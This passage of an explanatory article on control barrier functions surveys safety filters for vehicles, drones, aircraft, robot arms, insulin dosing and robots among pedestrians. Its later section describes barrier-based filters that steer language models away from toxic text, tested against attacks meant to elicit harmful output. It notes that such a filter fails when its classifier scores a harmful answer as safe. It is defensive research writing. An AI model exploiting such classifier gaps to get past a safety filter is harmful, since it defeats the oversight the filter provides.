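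That figure applies when the car ahead keeps its speed. If it may brake just as hard, the extra distance is 25 m. In their 2016 paper, Ames and colleagues derive barrier functions for this worst case by assuming that both cars brake at their maximum and computing how much the gap can shrink. They leave out air resistance, which is safe because drag only slows the following car further. They also give a simpler, more conservative version.

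The 2020 paper instead treats the limit on wheel force as a second safety constraint. Its controller sets how fast the force changes, and in the simulation it satisfied both the gap constraint and the force limit.

### Simulating a way out

For most machines, nobody has a formula for the braking distance, but a *backup set* allows software to use a simulation instead. Cosner and colleagues used a backup set for their Segway. It is a small set of states in which a known controller can keep the machine forever. A state counts as safe if, in a simulation of that controller starting there and running for a time T, the machine stays inside the original safe set throughout and ends in the backup set.

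For the braking vehicle, the backup set contains the states where the vehicle is stopped short of the wall, and the backup controller is full braking. The simulation then recovers the condition D ≥ v²/(2a) without anyone deriving it. However, T has to be at least as long as the stopping time, which is 2 seconds at 10 m/s. With T = 1 second, the simulation would end at 5 m/s, and the filter would classify the state as unsafe however far away the wall was.

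The software can check the simulated path only at discrete times, so the method adds a safety margin to cover the path between checks. Under the formula Cosner and colleagues use, checking every 0.1 seconds requires a margin of about 0.56 m for this vehicle at speeds up to 10 m/s. The filter has one linear constraint for each of the 21 times checked in a two-second simulation and one for the backup set, and remains a quadratic program.

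The resulting set is valid under the input limits because the backup controller respects them, but it is usually smaller than the largest possible safe set. For example, if the backup controller brakes in a straight line, the method rejects states from which the vehicle could stay safe only by swerving. The method also relies on the model for the whole manoeuvre, so an error in the estimated state or the dynamics can grow for up to T seconds.

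*Geofencing*, which keeps an aircraft inside a permitted region, suits this method well when the aircraft can hover. In *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022) kept a racing drone inside its fence at more than 100 km/h, with all the computation on a 10-gram microcontroller. At that speed, a drone that decelerates at 10 m/s² needs about 39 m to stop. To save computation, their method avoids the gradients that the quadratic program needs. It gives more weight to the backup controller as the drone nears the fence, as Singletary describes in his thesis. The backup controller also keeps the drone safe and stable if the radio link fails.

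A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air. If it flies straight at a fence at 50 m/s and can accelerate sideways at 10 m/s², it has to start turning 250 m away to end up parallel to the fence. If it could brake at the same rate, 125 m would be enough. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) demonstrates safe flight in simulation, including on a high-fidelity model, and finds that different barrier functions lead to qualitatively different behaviour. The paper leaves input limits and hardware tests to future work, and suggests using backup sets to handle the input limits.

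### Computing a barrier or learning one

A designer who has neither a formula nor a backup manoeuvre can have a computer search for the barrier function. For machines with few state variables, reachability analysis can do this by computing a value function on a grid. Cosner and colleagues mention another method, *sum-of-squares programming*, as a tool for finding backup sets.

Sum-of-squares programming relies on the fact that a polynomial is never negative if it is a sum of squares. For example, x² − 2x + 2 equals (x − 1)² + 1. To prove that a controller keeps a machine inside the set h ≥ 0, the solver looks for a polynomial p(x) such that

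dh/dt + p(x)h(x) is a sum of squares

Nagumo's test requires that dh/dt not be negative on the boundary, where h is zero. For the corridor vehicle with h = 1 − x² and the controller u = −x, dh/dt is 2x², which is a square and therefore never negative.

The search is a semidefinite program if h and the controller are fixed. If they are also unknown, the unknowns multiply each other, and the solver usually fixes some while it solves for the others. Anything that is not a polynomial, such as the sine of a Segway's pitch angle, needs a polynomial substitute with its own error bound. The matrix in the program also grows quickly with the number of state variables and the degree of the polynomials. At degree four, it is 15 × 15 for four variables and 91 × 91 for twelve. At degree six and twelve variables, it is 455 × 455. If the search fails, a barrier may still exist, because some nonnegative polynomials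 are not sums of squares.

Neural networks can represent more complicated functions. Training typically penalises the network wherever the barrier condition fails at a sampled state. Reviewing this work, Vahs and colleagues say that the approach scales poorly because it needs dense samples of the whole state space.

Low error on the samples does not prove that the barrier is valid, because a violation can lie between them. Suppose the condition holds at every sample with 0.1 to spare, and its value changes by at most 10 times the largest change in any state variable. The condition then holds wherever no variable differs from a sample by more than 0.01. If each variable ranges over one unit, covering the space takes 50 values per variable, or 6.25 million samples for four variables and about 2 × 10²⁰ for twelve. At each sample, the checker must also confirm that some input within the actuator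 limits satisfies the condition. The factor of 10 must be a proven bound, because an estimate from samples can miss faster changes between them.

Learned functions can be quite inaccurate even on tiny problems. In the two-particle test by Vahs and colleagues, the learned Lyapunov function should have been at or below zero whenever the belief was narrow enough, but it met this condition for only 42% of the narrow beliefs sampled.

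### Domains that lack one of the conditions

The kitchen robot in Singletary's thesis has a clear margin, the distance between the arm and the objects around it. But the robot has to grip a basket and hang it in a fryer, so the software removes each of these objects from the distance calculation when the robot has to touch it, and the barrier does not cover that object during contact. A margin for contact would have to limit force instead of distance, and force can jump within milliseconds of a touch. Deformable objects are harder still, because no short list of variables describes the shape of a cloth or the rice in a tilted bottle. Latent safety filters therefore learn a representation.

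In physiology, the margin can be easy to write but hard to justify. For insulin dosing, it could be the glucose level minus 70 mg/dL. However, insulin acts late, only lowers glucose, and cannot be removed once given, so the most a controller that only doses insulin can do to prevent low glucose is stop dosing. A valid margin would have to subtract the fall still to come from earlier doses, much as the vehicle's margin subtracts its braking distance. That fall differs between patients and depends on meals.

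The controller has no control over how people move. A robot that drives at 2 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² needs 1 m and one second to stop. A pedestrian walking toward it at 1.5 m/s covers another 1.5 m in that second, so the robot has to start braking 2.5 m away. Even then, no input can prevent the pedestrian from walking into the stationary robot, so the designer has to settle for a weaker requirement, for example that the robot is never moving when contact occurs.

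| Domain | Margin | Effect of the input | Fallback | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot or hovering drone | Distance to obstacle minus its radius | After one or two derivatives | Stop | Estimating speed |
| Cruise control | Gap minus headway distance | Immediate | Brake | Braking by the car ahead |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | Distance to fence | Through turning | Circle | Room to turn |
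| Kitchen robot arm | Distance to objects | Through joint motion | Stop | Objects it must touch |
| Insulin dosing | Glucose above a limit | Late, and only downward | Stop dosing | Doses still acting |
| Robot among pedestrians | Distance to people | On the robot only | Stop | People who keep walking |

### Barrier functions for language models

Every margin in the table is a physical quantity that two people would measure the same way with the same instrument. Researchers have also tried barrier functions on the output of language models, where the harm is toxic or dangerous text and no such instrument exists. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and represents each token internally as a long list of numbers.

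*Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes one method that removes undesirable words from the model's options for the next word, and another that adds a one-token prefix to every prompt. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) and *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) instead describe methods that work inside the network.

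| | Singh and colleagues | Tran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| State | The numbers for all tokens | The numbers for the latest token at an intermediate layer |
| Time | Depth in the network | Position in the text |
| Dynamics | A continuous version of the network's equations | Rate of change equals the input |
| Input | A change to the first token | A change to the state itself |
| Margin | A threshold minus the last token's toxicity score | The output of a learned safety classifier |

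In the method by Singh and colleagues, the input acts on the first token and the margin h depends on the last, so the relative degree is two, as it is for the distance to the wall. Their contribution is a filter that keeps h above a chosen buffer ε, whereas an ordinary barrier lets it get arbitrarily close to zero. The filter uses a function such as log(h/(h − ε)), which grows without limit as h falls to ε. As with the vehicle, the starting state must not be approaching the threshold too fast.

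The theorem requires a smooth classifier. If the real one is not smooth, the filter uses a smooth substitute, and the largest difference between the two is subtracted from the buffer. With a buffer of 0.1 and a difference of at most 0.04, the real classifier keeps a margin of at least 0.06. The theorem also places no limit on the input and does not account for the network's separate layers, rounding errors or random choice of words. Singh and colleagues tested the filter on a small simulated network and state that their guarantees apply to this model and its score, not to the behaviour of a deployed language model.

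Tran and colleagues use the simplest dynamics possible, the same as for the vehicle that sets its own velocity. Their filter intervenes only when the classifier output is already below zero, so it relies on the fact that barrier conditions tend to push a system back into its safe set. A larger slope α therefore gives a stronger correction here, whereas it delayed braking for the vehicle approaching the wall.

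Tran and colleagues tested the method on four model families against ten types of attack designed to elicit harmful text. It substantially reduced the attacks' success rate, and its steering computation ran 58 to 79 times as fast as that of the closest earlier method. These results support the filter as a practical defence but do not validate the barrier. The training data label whole responses, so all tokens in an unsafe response count as unsafe, even those in a harmless opening sentence. The method's guarantee is conditional on the classifier capturing the intended notion of safety.

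A language model is easier to observe and control than a vehicle, but its safety constraint is harder to specify. The designer can read and change every number in the network, and can end the reply as a fallback. Whether text is harmful, though, depends on who reads it and why, and a classifier only approximates the judgements of the people or software that labelled its training data. If the classifier gives a harmful answer a good score, the model can produce that answer without violating the filter's constraint.

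### Partial observation adds to the difficulty

Belief-space methods still need a valid margin on the full state. The 2026 particle architecture explicitly assumes that the margin's reciprocal, 1/h, is already a valid barrier function when the state is known. The distance to a wall meets this assumption if the robot controls its velocity directly. Distance alone does not meet it for a double integrator such as the floating platform, so the designer has to supply a margin that also depends on speed. The 2023 belief barrier also starts from a margin on the state, and Vahs and colleagues call the result a candidate barrier function.

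Uncertainty also makes the fallback harder to find, because one manoeuvre has to work for all the states the machine might be in, or for enough of them to meet the risk limit. Finding one is easy for the braking vehicle, because full braking is safe whether it is 12 m from the wall at 10 m/s or 30 m away at 5 m/s. Once it has stopped, it can wait for a better measurement.

An aircraft has no such option when its sensors have not established whether the nearest fence is on its left or its right. Turning either way could take it toward the fence, and it travels 50 m every second until it gets a reading.
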